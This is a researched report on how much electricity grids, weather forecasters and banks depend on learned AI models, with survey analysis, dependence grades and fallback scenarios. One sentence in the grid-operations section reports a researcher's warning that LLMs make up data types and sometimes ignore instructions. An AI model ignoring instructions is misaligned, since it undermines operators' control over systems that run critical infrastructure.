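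Bridewell, another security company, commissioned a survey of 600 security professionals who work in critical infrastructure in the UK. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* reports that 36% of organisations used AI to automate their response to incidents and 35% used it to help search for hidden attackers. The sectors included energy, finance, rail and water, so this sample fits critical infrastructure much better than Cisco's. But these tools watch networks for intruders, so the failure of one could interrupt the water supply only if an attack got through in the meantime or the tool could disconnect equipment by itself.

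Even well-chosen survey respondents may not know what equipment they have. Bridewell's chief technology officer, Martin Riley, said in a briefing on the company's survey that the largest challenge with industrial control systems is knowing what assets are there. Engineers can explain how a safety system works, he said, but not how many devices are on the network behind it. They are unlikely to report an AI model inside a device they don't know about.

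Vendors have an interest in high numbers, since few buyers want to be the last to adopt AI, but low numbers can also help them sell. Nozomi Networks, for example, put the 7.9% figure in its headline, and its chief executive used the findings to argue that defenders need to adopt AI to keep up with attackers.

### How the wording changes the result

The same people answered both questions, so the gap between 87.7% and 7.9% comes entirely from what was asked. The 87.7% includes any company that plans to look at a product next year, while the 7.9% leaves out any company that relies heavily on one AI tool for one function. The share of companies that use AI for OT security must lie between the two figures.

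The release also lists how many respondents reported using AI for particular functions:

- detecting threats: 33.8%
- monitoring networks for anomalies: 31.5%
- supporting security analysts: 24.5%
- responding to incidents: 22.2%

These figures must include pilots or plans as well as deployments, unless Takepoint put the question to a smaller group. They add up to 112%. If only 7.9% of respondents had AI deployed for more than one function, those companies could account for at most 31.6 points, by having it for all four. The other 80.4 points would have to come from companies with exactly one function each. AI would then be in use at 88.3% of companies or more, slightly above the 87.7% that were at least planning to use it.

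The same effect appears in the figures for AI agents. Nearly half of the respondents had at least formally evaluated an agent for OT security. About 21% had one in a pilot, proof of concept or live use, including 5.0% with one in live use. A journalist could accurately write either that "nearly half of industrial companies are moving ahead with AI agents" or that "one in twenty uses them".

Survey figures can also grow as people repeat them. A Eurobarometer survey, one of the EU's regular opinion polls, found that 42% of small and mid-sized European companies used AI or algorithmic management (AM), meaning software that directs or monitors workers. According to Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*, this use was limited and experimental, and another 21% of companies planned to adopt the technologies, for a total of 63%. The headline of Europe Data's *Close to two thirds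 of European SMEs already use or plan to* (2026) mentions both use and plans, but the page's summary says that close to two thirds "already use AI, AM or automated systems". The summary therefore counts plans as current use, leaves out that the use was limited and experimental, and broadens the category to include any automated system.

Two questions in Cisco's survey of people at utilities seem to contradict each other. One asked where in grid operations they expected AI to have the greatest business impact over the next three to five years. Energy forecasting and demand planning came first, with 60%. The other asked what their organisations planned to use AI for over the next five years, and forecasting power demand came last of ten options, with 31%. Perhaps many utilities already forecast demand with learned models and saw nothing left to plan, which would fit NERC's ranking. Or perhaps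 different people answered the two questions. Readers would judge the importance of demand forecasting very differently depending on which result they saw.

The table lists the main figures for infrastructure. They differ so much partly because each one measures something different.

| Source | Type | Who answered | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NERC, 2024 | Industry body | 47 responses from the North American grid industry | Using AI to predict events | 38% |
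| data.europa.eu, 2025 data | Official statistics | EU electricity and utility companies | Any AI technology on Eurostat's list | 34% |
| Cisco, 2026 | Vendor | More than 175 people at large utilities | Broad or mature deployment | 62% |
| Computer Weekly, on Bridewell's 2026 survey | Vendor | 600 security staff in UK infrastructure | Automating incident response | 36% |
| Nozomi Networks, 2026 | Vendor | Respondents to an OT security survey | Using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security | 87.7% |
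| Nozomi Networks, 2026 | Vendor | The same respondents | AI deployed for several security functions | 7.9% |

### Government registers

Auditors have found that registers of AI systems list some conventional software as AI and leave out some real AI. NERC's interviewers came across the same two kinds of mistake. The registers contain these errors even though officials list each system separately, which ought to make registers more precise than surveys, where respondents answer for a whole organisation.

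US federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of the inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two months later GAO reported on the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, whose inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity. Officials told GAO that one of the two was not AI. The department reviewed entries before publishing them but did not check whether each one was AI.

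Official registers can greatly undercount AI. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 Dutch government organisations had 433 AI systems, some of them still experimental. Only about 5% of these, or roughly 20 systems, were in the country's public algorithm register, so an estimate based on the register would have been too low by a factor of about 20. The Court got its own count by surveying the organisations, some of which may have overlooked older models.

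Britain's central government departments must publish records of some algorithmic tools, mainly those that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people, whether or not the tools learned from data. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted that only 33 records were public in January 2025. Even a complete set would be hard to use for counting AI, because it would mix learned components with conventional software and leave out many models that work in the background.

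The bigger limitation is that these registers cover governments' own systems, while private companies and local authorities run most infrastructure. In the United States, for instance, towns, local districts and private companies run nearly all of the country's approximately 50,000 community water systems, and none of these operators has to report to a federal inventory. Coverage is also close to zero for commercial banks and telephone networks. It is better for infrastructure the federal government operates itself, such as air traffic control and many of the largest dams. Overall, the registers cover too little infrastructure to support even a rough estimate of how common AI is in it.

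### What these sources can measure

Surveys and registers mostly measure whether AI is present. The four grades of dependence range from AI that nobody uses to AI with no workable fallback, and a company that truthfully says it uses AI could be at any grade except the first. Surveys are also poor at finding the first grade, since staff are least likely to know about a model that nobody has switched on.

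Questions about particular tasks come closest to distinguishing the higher grades. NERC's low score for switching orders suggests that AI had a small role in the work nearest to the equipment in 2024, and its higher score for load forecasting suggests mostly advisory use. But a score from 0 to 5 can't rule out closed-loop use. None of the published figures measures fallbacks, so they can't distinguish a utility that would barely be affected by losing its model from one that would have to cut off customers.

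Better survey questions would help only if companies knew the answers. Nozomi Networks reports that 11.9% of respondents to the Takepoint survey had drawn up and checked a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly affect equipment, safety or the running of the service. Most of the others would have to guess if asked how much their service depends on AI. They could answer a more concrete question about when they last switched the model off, for how long, and what got worse.

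## How much of running an electricity grid is learned from data?

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. Some of the software that keeps this balance acts within milliseconds, and some plans months ahead. Engineers wrote nearly all of the fast software as thresholds and equations. Learned components do much of the forecasting, which is consistent with load forecasting's high score in NERC's survey. The slower planning programs use those forecasts as inputs.

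System operators run this software for whole regions. ERCOT runs it for most of Texas, PJM for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, CAISO for most of California, and AEMO in Australia.

### Milliseconds to minutes

Protective relays are the fastest part of the system. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a breaker if they indicate a fault, such as a tree touching the wire. The simplest kind follows a single rule, such as opening the breaker when the current exceeds 2,000 amperes.

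PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by a committee of relay engineers, points out that conventional relay protection is already a form of classification. Nearly every relay computes features of the electrical signal and compares them with thresholds to tell "fault" from "no fault". Engineers set these thresholds using physics and experience, while a learned classifier would get them by fitting to data.

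PSRC doubts that the second approach would usually be better. It is unclear why a learned classifier would succeed where the relay fails if it uses the same features, or why anyone should trust it with people's lives and equipment worth millions of dollars if it uses abstract features with no visible connection to the physics. PSRC sees more promise where the physical models are weak. For example, a broken wire lying on dry ground may draw too little current to cross any sensible threshold.

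At least one relay product contains a neural network. When lightning strikes one of a line's three wires, the relay can disconnect just that wire and reconnect it about a second later, by which time the arc has usually gone out. Sometimes the two live wires keep a weaker "secondary" arc burning, and reconnecting then brings the fault back and shuts down the whole line. The product detects this arc by combining the weighted results of several methods, including the neural network, a method based on harmonics and another based on voltage angles. PSRC's example of the network has nine neurons and was trained mostly on simulated arcs and partly on recordings from customers' lines.

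This is a learned component in closed-loop use, and it works faster than any person could. Its fallback is unusually good because the other methods always run alongside it.

PSRC's other example of AI already in use is a program that helped a Colombian utility choose relay settings after a blackout in part of the country's grid. The best settings it found scored 50.2% on the program's own measure, compared with 27.8% for conventional ones. The committee calls the program AI because it searches for settings with fuzzy logic and an evolutionary algorithm. It didn't learn anything from past data, so under this report's working definition it is an optimiser.

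Frequency control works over seconds. If a power station fails, the frequency of the whole grid starts to fall, and governors at other stations respond by raising their output in proportion. With a typical setting of 5%, a drop of 0.06 hertz on a 60-hertz grid raises a station's output by 2% of its capacity. A central program then corrects what remains. Every few seconds it calculates:

area error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

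Suppose β is 10,000 megawatts (MW) per hertz, exports are on schedule and the frequency is 0.02 hertz low. The error is −200 MW, so the program signals power stations to produce 200 MW more. Engineers set β, and the program is a feedback controller much like the one on the water main. If the program fails, the governors keep working without it and operators can phone the power stations.

There is little pressure to replace this method. According to PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026), PJM beat its 99% target for keeping the area error within limits in every month from January 2025 up to the report. ERCOT suggests that machine learning could correct its forecasts of inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in frequency), but a conventional model produces its current forecasts.

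State estimation takes place every few minutes. Operators need to know the voltage everywhere on the grid, but their meters are imperfect and don't cover every point. The standard method is weighted least squares, which finds the set of voltages *x* that minimises:

J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the reading from meter *i*, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if the voltages are *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight. For instance, if one meter on a line reads 100 MW with a typical error of 1 MW, and another reads 106 MW with a typical error of 2 MW, the best estimate of the flow is 101.2 MW.

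The state estimator solves for the grid's present voltages. Its functions hᵢ come from circuit laws and the known properties of each line, not from past data. The method looks a lot like machine learning because analysts also use least squares to fit regressions. McMenamin and Monforte (1998), in *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks*, showed that even the neural networks then used for load forecasting are flexible nonlinear equations that least squares can fit. If the estimator fails to find a solution, operators still have the raw readings and the last good estimate.

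### Choosing which power stations run

Most large power stations can't start instantly, so the operator has to choose a day ahead which ones to switch on. This is the unit-commitment problem. In a simple version, the optimiser minimises the total cost over all hours *t* and power stations *i*:

Σₜ Σᵢ (cᵢ pᵢₜ + fᵢ uᵢₜ + sᵢ vᵢₜ)

The output of station *i* in hour *t* is pᵢₜ, and each megawatt-hour costs cᵢ. The variable uᵢₜ is 1 if the station is on and 0 if it is off, and fᵢ is the hourly cost of keeping it on. In an hour when the station starts, vᵢₜ is 1 and adds the starting cost sᵢ. The solution has to satisfy these conditions in every hour:

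- Σᵢ pᵢₜ = Dₜ, so that supply equals the forecast demand.
- Σᵢ (Pᵢᵐᵃˣ uᵢₜ − pᵢₜ) ≥ Rₜ, so that the stations already running have at least Rₜ of spare capacity.
- Pᵢᵐⁱⁿ uᵢₜ ≤ pᵢₜ ≤ Pᵢᵐᵃˣ uᵢₜ, so that each station stays within its limits.
- vᵢₜ ≥ uᵢₜ − uᵢ,ₜ₋₁, so that switching a station on counts as a start.

Real versions of the problem add limits on power lines, minimum running times and many other constraints. The on-off choices make it hard to solve. ERCOT has about 1,250 generating units, so a day could involve up to 30,000 hourly choices. The choice in one hour also depends on the choices in other hours. A station that costs $20,000 to start and saves $4,000 an hour is only worth starting if it will run for more than five hours.

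People wrote every part of this scheduling formulation. Machine learning usually enters through the forecasts of demand (Dₜ) and of wind and solar output, and the reserve Rₜ may also depend on a learned model. A different forecast could change the schedule completely.

Every five minutes or so, a similar optimiser decides how much each running station should produce. The on-off choices are mostly settled by then, which makes the problem much easier. The optimiser also needs a forecast, but only for the next few minutes. Its instructions typically go to power stations without anyone approving each one, so a learned forecast at this stage is in closed-loop use. The forecast has a simple fallback, because demand five minutes from now is usually close to current demand plus the normal change for that time of day.

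### Neural networks since the 1990s

Load forecasting suits machine learning well. Operators have years of hourly records, they can check each forecast against actual demand the next day, and demand depends on temperature, time of day and day of the week in ways that a straight line doesn't capture. For example, heating raises demand on cold days and air conditioning raises it on hot days, so demand is lowest when temperatures are mild.

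In 1995 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research organisation, reported that 20 utilities had installed its neural-network forecaster, ANNSTLF, and that several were using it online. It could forecast electricity demand up to seven days ahead. A separate neural network estimated the next day's hourly temperatures from the previous day's temperatures and the predicted high and low.

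The number of users kept growing. The 1997 paper *ANNSTLF* counted 32 utilities in the US and Canada, and a 1998 paper of the same name, by Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam, counted 35. The 1998 paper introduced the third generation of the software and described the software as widely accepted by the industry. In the same year, McMenamin and Monforte wrote that utilities were only "beginning" to use neural networks. Both descriptions are reasonable, because 35 is few compared with the roughly 3,000 utilities in the US alone, but the 35 may have included some very large ones.

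Modern forecasts are fairly accurate. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in the February edition of PJM's *System Operations Report*, put the average error of PJM's load forecast in January at 1.73% over all hours and 1.87% at the daily peak. Their March edition gives 1.76% and 1.71% for February, and their May edition gives 1.44% and 1.33% for April. Even so, at PJM's record winter peak of 143,858 MW, set in January 2025, an error of 1.87% would be about 2,700 MW, more than the output of two large nuclear reactors. PJM listed reliable short-term forecasting among its reasons for getting through the cold spell that month.

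Wind is harder to forecast. Over much of a turbine's range, its output rises with the cube of the wind speed, so a 10% error in speed becomes an error of about 33% in power. Forecasters usually convert a weather forecast into expected output, using either the manufacturer's power curve or a model fitted to the wind farm's own records. Solar output is easier to forecast on clear days, because the sun's position is known exactly, but passing clouds can make a forecast wrong within minutes. For both wind and solar, operators can forecast the next ten minutes by assuming that current conditions will continue, but this doesn't work for the next day.

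### What ERCOT has deployed

ERCOT's August 2025 review is unusually specific about which learned models a grid operator runs. Two of them forecast how much energy is stored in the Texas grid's batteries and how much power will be used by large flexible loads, mostly sites like cryptocurrency mines that can cut back when electricity is expensive. Both quantities barely mattered to the grid a decade ago.

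Each tool averages the forecasts of seven models. Six are decision trees or ensembles that usually consist of them, and the seventh is a support vector regression, which fits a curve while ignoring small errors. A recurrent neural network called an LSTM, which processes readings in order and carries information forward from earlier ones, provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather conditions. Every hour, the tools update their forecasts for the next two hours in five-minute steps and for the next day and week in hourly steps.

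ERCOT says the models train again at the start of every day on the previous 240 hours of data. This helps them keep up as companies add new batteries. It also means that after ten mild days, the training data contain no freezes or heatwaves, which may be why ERCOT wanted another model for extreme weather. The review gives these average errors for a typical week:

| Forecast | All hours | 6 to 9 a.m. | 4 to 7 p.m. |
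| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy stored in batteries | 6.23% (619 MWh) | 6.35% (631 MWh) | 4.32% (429 MWh) |
| Large flexible loads | 6.62% (185 MW) | 4.83% (135 MW) | 16.01% (449 MW) |

The forecast for flexible loads is least accurate in the early evening, when solar output fades and spare capacity is often lowest. Customers with flexible loads are probably reacting to prices, in ways that are hard to predict. Still, 449 MW is less than 1% of demand on a busy day in Texas. ERCOT's staff see both forecasts in an internal web tool for analysing problems, so the forecasts are only advisory. Without them, staff would still have live readings from the batteries.

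ERCOT is also developing a learned system to replace the conventional software that checks electricity prices for mistakes, most of which come from bad input data in the five-minute dispatch program. At the time of the review, ERCOT used hand-written rules for this, a process it called slow and prone to error, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. The new tool combines standard statistical tests for outliers with logistic regression, boosted trees, an LSTM and transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs. Early results suggested that it found the causes of errors faster. As long as ERCOT kept the old rules, a failure of the new tool would leave it no worse off than before.

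ERCOT says adoption of AI has been slow, partly because the models are hard to interpret. Engineers hesitate to act on a recommendation they can't check against their own knowledge of the grid. ERCOT also cites data that are scattered across departments and often incomplete, how few of its staff have experience with machine learning, and NERC security standards that limit its use of cloud computing.

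The review's section on current uses doesn't mention ERCOT's main demand forecast. Elsewhere, the review says that traditional approaches "rely heavily on historical data and linear models", and its definition of machine learning includes linear regression. If ERCOT's main forecast contains a regression, the review's list may be missing ERCOT's most important learned component.

### Experiments at PJM and in Australia

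PJM has been more open than most grid operators about its failures. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a boosted-tree model that forecast the flow of power between PJM and its neighbours. The model did very well in tests for some of the connections, and PJM planned to put it into operation. But the team consisted of volunteers with other jobs, and PJM dropped the model because nobody had time to maintain it.

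PJM reported that its real-time market ran short of reserves for two five-minute intervals on June 2, 2026, after a generator failed while net flows out of PJM were rising quickly. There is no way to know whether the abandoned model would have helped.

Other projects failed for different reasons. One tool detected unusual patterns in local demand as a storm crossed the region, but it didn't show operators how to respond. Another processed maintenance tickets to identify when new equipment was about to enter service, but each company wrote its tickets differently, and the text needed so much preparation that PJM left the job to people.

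The most sensitive experiment involved load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to protect the rest. PJM had to order this during a violent storm in 2022, when 16 transmission lines or other facilities were out of service and the situation was much more complicated than its tools were designed for. Researchers later combined an optimiser with a learned clustering method to work out how much demand to cut and which local circuits to disconnect. Their tests succeeded, but Walter and colleagues report that an operator would still have to check each plan before PJM issued it.

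AEMO has given a learned model more influence. Its Forecast Uncertainty Measure estimates how wrong the forecasts might be, based on factors such as the weather, the time of day and past errors. AEMO uses this estimate to set reserves, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), the brief from the six operators' meeting that September. The traditional "N-2" rule requires enough reserve to survive two major failures at once, but the learned estimate overrides this rule when it indicates more uncertainty.

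Using a learned model this way is sensible if, as the brief suggests, it can only raise the reserve above the N-2 level. Customers pay for some unnecessary reserve if the model overestimates the uncertainty, but the grid keeps the protection it had before if the model misses a risk. By contrast, at the time of its 2025 review, ERCOT calculated its reserve needs once a year. It acknowledged that this could sometimes leave too little reserve and suggested machine learning as a remedy.

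### What happens if the forecast is lost

Suppose demand on a grid will peak at 70,000 MW tomorrow, but the learned forecast predicts 67,900 MW. The forecast is 2,100 MW, or 3%, too low. An error of that size is roughly twice PJM's recent average and is plausible on a bad day.

The operator has 4,000 MW of reserves. It keeps 1,400 MW in case the largest power station fails, which leaves 2,600 MW for forecast errors. As the afternoon gets hotter than expected, the operator uses 2,100 MW of that 2,600 MW without customers noticing, and 500 MW remains.

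Suppose the forecasting system crashes the day before. The operators look for a similar past day and find last Thursday, when demand peaked at 64,200 MW and the high was 36°C. Tomorrow's expected high is 38°C, and their rule of thumb is that each extra degree adds 800 MW, so they predict 65,800 MW. This is 4,200 MW, or 6%, too low.

| | Learned forecast | Similar past day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted peak | 67,900 MW | 65,800 MW |
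| Shortfall against actual demand | 2,100 MW | 4,200 MW |
| Left of the 2,600 MW for forecast errors | 500 MW | None; 1,600 MW short |
| Left of all 4,000 MW of reserves | 1,900 MW | None; 200 MW short |

If the operators did nothing else, they would use up all their reserves and still need another 200 MW from imports or from large customers willing to cut back. A power station failure at that point could force them to disconnect some customers. But they know their forecast is crude, so they would schedule at least 1,600 MW of extra capacity the day before. At $25 per megawatt-hour for six hours, that would cost $240,000. If demand averages 55,000 MW that day and power costs $40 per megawatt-hour, losing the forecast would add less than 0.5% to an electricity cost of about $53 million.

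The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. The service continues, at a higher cost and with somewhat greater risk. In practice, the operators would do better than this because they could correct their prediction during the morning as they saw actual demand.

Drift would be more dangerous than a crash here, because nobody would have scheduled the extra capacity if the learned system itself had predicted 65,800 MW. The COVID-19 pandemic caused drift in the safer direction. Walter and colleagues report that average weekday peaks in PJM's region fell by 10.4% between March and May 2020, so a model fitted to earlier years would have predicted too much demand.

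### Maintenance, agents and language models

Grid companies plan maintenance weeks or months ahead, and learned models can help them decide which equipment to inspect first. Without a model, they can inspect equipment on a fixed schedule. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that US utilities were using AI to prioritize inspections and forecast demand, but that uneven results and outputs they couldn't audit were limiting wider use.

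The operator then has to approve each request to take equipment out of service, because a line that is safe to disconnect in April may be needed in August. At CAISO, staff in several departments read each request, look up past data and run calculations to see how it would affect the grid, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. CAISO began testing an LLM system for this work in 2025, and its *2025 Year in Review* still called the system a pilot.

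By mid-2026, CAISO, which coordinates reliability for much of the western US, was regularly using an AI system to help review outage requests. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes a conference panel at which CAISO presented the results. CAISO receives more than 700 new outage requests a day, which take around 40 hours of staff time to review. Each night, the system goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. It compares them with past outages, checks the modelling and likely market effects, and flags anything odd before reviewers start work. One of its AI agents answers questions about operating procedures and cites the relevant documents. Another monitors critical outages and sends alerts as conditions change.

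Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system. He gives figures for speed but not for how many problems the system missed or flagged wrongly, which would be a better guide to how far reviewers can rely on it. Reviewers keep the final decision and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. The vendor calls the parts "agents", but the actions described are looking things up, writing reports and raising alerts, and none involves opening a breaker.

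The system is therefore advisory, and if it failed, CAISO could return to the old process, which took 40 hours of work. But if CAISO had cut its review teams because the system made them faster, it would struggle to return to that process within a day.

Several US national laboratories are building assistants that would work closer to live operations. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes eGridGPT, which combines LLMs with a simulated copy of the grid to advise control-room staff. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a related tool that interprets alarms and runs on the operator's own computers. Argonne National Laboratory reports that its assistant, GridMind, consistently gave correct results when tested with different AI models. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the Energy Department is also funding AI tools to support operators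 in real time.

Many of these designs leave the physics to conventional software. At the panel that Khuhro describes, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that LLMs make up types of data and sometimes ignore instructions. His laboratory's agents call an ordinary power-flow solver and then run the standard checks on any action they recommend. In such a system, the LLM chooses which calculations to run, and the solver does them using equations that people wrote.

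Some of the most active work in 2026 is in planning. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT and MIT are developing machine learning to help connect new projects to the grid. PJM and the utility Duke Energy already use AI for parts of that process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. A failure in these planning tools could delay a solar farm by months, but it wouldn't affect the current electricity supply.

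### How dependent is each task?

The table applies the four grades of dependence to a typical large grid. "None" means the task normally has no learned component of its own.

| Task | Time scale | Main method | Learned part | Fallback | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protective relays | Milliseconds | Thresholds | Rare; a small neural network in one product | Other detection methods in the same relay | None; 3 where present |
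| Frequency control | Seconds | Feedback control | Normally none | Governors; phone calls | None |
| State estimation | Minutes | Weighted least squares | Normally none | Raw readings; last good estimate | None |
| Five-minute dispatch | Minutes | Optimiser | Sometimes the demand forecast | Current demand plus the usual change | 3 where the forecast is learned |
| Unit commitment | A day | Optimiser | Forecasts of demand, wind and solar | Cruder forecasts and more reserve | 2 |
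| Load forecasts | Hours to a week | Regression, tree ensembles, neural networks | Yes | A similar past day | 2 |
| Wind and solar forecasts | Minutes to days | Weather forecasts plus fitted models | Usually | Physics-based weather forecasts and power curves | 2, with a weaker fallback |
| Maintenance planning | Days to months | Engineering studies and staff review | Failure predictions; LLM review at CAISO | Calendars and manual review | 2 |

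These grades are judgements and could be wrong for a particular company. New York's utility regulator evidently lacks the information to check them. In September 2026 it ordered utilities to list all their uses of AI because the extent of that use "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*.

Wind and solar forecasts seem the most likely to reach grade 4. Electricity demand follows people's weekly habits, so a similar past day is a decent guide to it, but last Thursday's wind is nearly useless for predicting tomorrow's. The operator of a grid with 30,000 MW of wind turbines could hardly keep enough reserve to cover a day on which it had no idea how hard the wind would blow, so if it lost one weather forecast, it would need another.

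At present a utility could get its weather forecasts from a conventional, physics-based model, but utilities are starting to use learned weather models too. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper said in September that it would base its load forecasts on one from Google. According to Utility Dive, a one-degree difference in temperature can change the utility's demand by about 100 MW, and buying emergency power on a very hot or cold day can cost it up to $100,000 an hour. Its fallback is the kind of physics-based forecast it used before, which will be available only as long as somebody keeps running those models.

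## How much do banks, forecasters, networks, waterworks and transport depend on AI?

### Weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services, still runs a physics-based weather model, IFS. In February 2025, it also put a learned model, AIFS, into operation. On July 1 that year, it added a version of AIFS that makes 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). This version runs "side by side" with IFS, and ECMWF upgraded the two together in May 2026.

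IFS starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. AIFS learned its behaviour from past weather. As *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains, the model first trains on data from 1979 to 2022. It receives the state of the atmosphere *x* at one moment and six hours earlier, and learns to predict the state six hours later:

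x(t + 6 hours) = f(x(t), x(t − 6 hours))

For longer forecasts, the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Errors can build up over these steps. A second phase of training therefore runs the model on its own predictions, up to 72 hours ahead.

The learned forecasts are often better than the physics-based ones. On a published ECMWF scorecard, the 51-member version improved on its physics-based counterpart by up to 25%, although it did worse on temperatures high in the atmosphere. In the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF found that AIFS also forecast waves and snow cover better than the latest IFS.

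Extreme rain is a weak point. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 millimetres of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. AIFS and IFS both predicted too little rain at the peak, and ECMWF found that AIFS seemed to fall further short. One likely reason is that AIFS uses grid cells about 30 kilometres wide, compared with about 9 for IFS, so it averages a downpour in a single valley over a larger area.

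AIFS also depends on IFS, because it takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system's analysis, a best estimate of the current weather everywhere. When ECMWF changed IFS in 2026, it had to adapt the learned model too, and ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that training on data from the new version clearly helped. Forecasters could still use IFS if AIFS failed, but an IFS failure would soon leave them without either system.

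The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) used AI models in its live operations for the first time in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the season's forecasts with where the storms actually went. These are the average errors for Atlantic storms, in nautical miles:

| Forecast | 24 hours ahead | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
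| NHC's official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind (learned) | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| ECMWF (physics-based) | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| US global model (physics-based) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |

Three days ahead, DeepMind's forecast error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's and about half that of the main US physics-based model. Cangialosi and colleagues say it "slightly" outperformed NHC, which seems to understate the difference a little. The sample is small, though, with 103 forecasts at three days and 59 at five, and it leaves out the first two storms of the season because DeepMind's model wasn't yet available.

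NHC's public account is harder to reconcile with these numbers. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". That may be true over several seasons, but for Atlantic storm tracks in 2025 it was true only at five days. DeepMind has kept its lead in 2026. Its track forecasts up to September 6 were better than NHC's and those of every other publicly available model, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

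Even so, NHC's forecasters use the model only as guidance. They compare it with the physics-based models and write the official forecast themselves. They still improve on the models, particularly for storms that strengthen very quickly. For those storms, Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official Atlantic forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every forecast range.

NHC's records also allow a rough estimate of what it would lose without AI. Its average three-day error in the Atlantic was 89.8 nautical miles in 2020 to 2024, before it used these models, and 85.2 in 2025. (The 2025 figure is higher than the one in the table because it covers more forecasts.) Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so AI may account for little of the difference. NHC's errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, and nearly all of that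 improvement came before 2025. Losing DeepMind's model today would probably set NHC's accuracy back a few years. That would matter to people deciding whether to evacuate, but they would still have a forecast, so this is grade 2 (advisory use with a good fallback).

### Payments and banking

The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours, while a bank has a fraction of a second to decide whether a card payment is genuine, because the customer is waiting at the till.

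When someone taps a card, the shop's terminal sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. A learned model scores the request using details such as the amount, the type of shop, and how long ago and how far away the last purchase was. The bank's software then compares the score with a threshold and approves or refuses the payment, which makes this closed-loop use. HNC Software, now part of the credit-scoring company FICO, began selling a neural network for the job in 1992, around the time utilities were starting to install them for load forecasting.

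The threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose *p* is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* is the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and *c* is the cost of refusing an honest customer. Refusing is cheaper on average if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means:

p > c / (L + c)

If annoying an honest customer costs the bank £5, the threshold for a £200 payment is 5/205, or 2.4%, so the bank refuses many payments that are almost certainly genuine. People wrote this formula, but the fraud probability *p* comes from the learned model, and nobody has a good equation for it.

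People couldn't take over the job of scoring card payments. Visa said in 2019 that it had used AI to score all of the more than 127 billion payments it processed the year before, in about a millisecond each. It processed an average of roughly 4,000 payments a second. If a person needed five minutes to check each one, Visa would need 1.2 million people working at any given moment. Checking only one payment in a thousand would still take 1,200.

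The realistic fallback is a set of hand-written rules, such as refusing purchases above £500 in a country the customer has never visited. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 10,000 are fraudulent, with an average value of £80. The figures below are invented, but they show how the service would get worse:

| | Learned model | Hand-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds stopped | 7,000 | 4,000 |
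| Losses from the rest | £240,000 | £480,000 |
| Honest payments refused | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Under the rules, 99% of honest customers can still pay. The bank loses an extra £240,000 a day, and another 80,000 payments fail at the till. A bank could tolerate that for a day or two. Card fraud scoring is therefore grade 3, closed-loop with a fallback, but over several weeks criminals would probably work out the rules and losses would climb.

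Eurostat's figures leave out banks. The best survey of AI in finance comes from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which have surveyed British financial firms several times. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms. Only a third of them used AI to detect fraud, but the sample includes fund managers and insurers, which helps explain the low share. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, a kind of tree ensemble that grid operators also use, with 32% of reported uses.

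In that edition, firms also reported some automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses. Of these, 24% (about 13% of all uses) were semi-autonomous, meaning that people oversee critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

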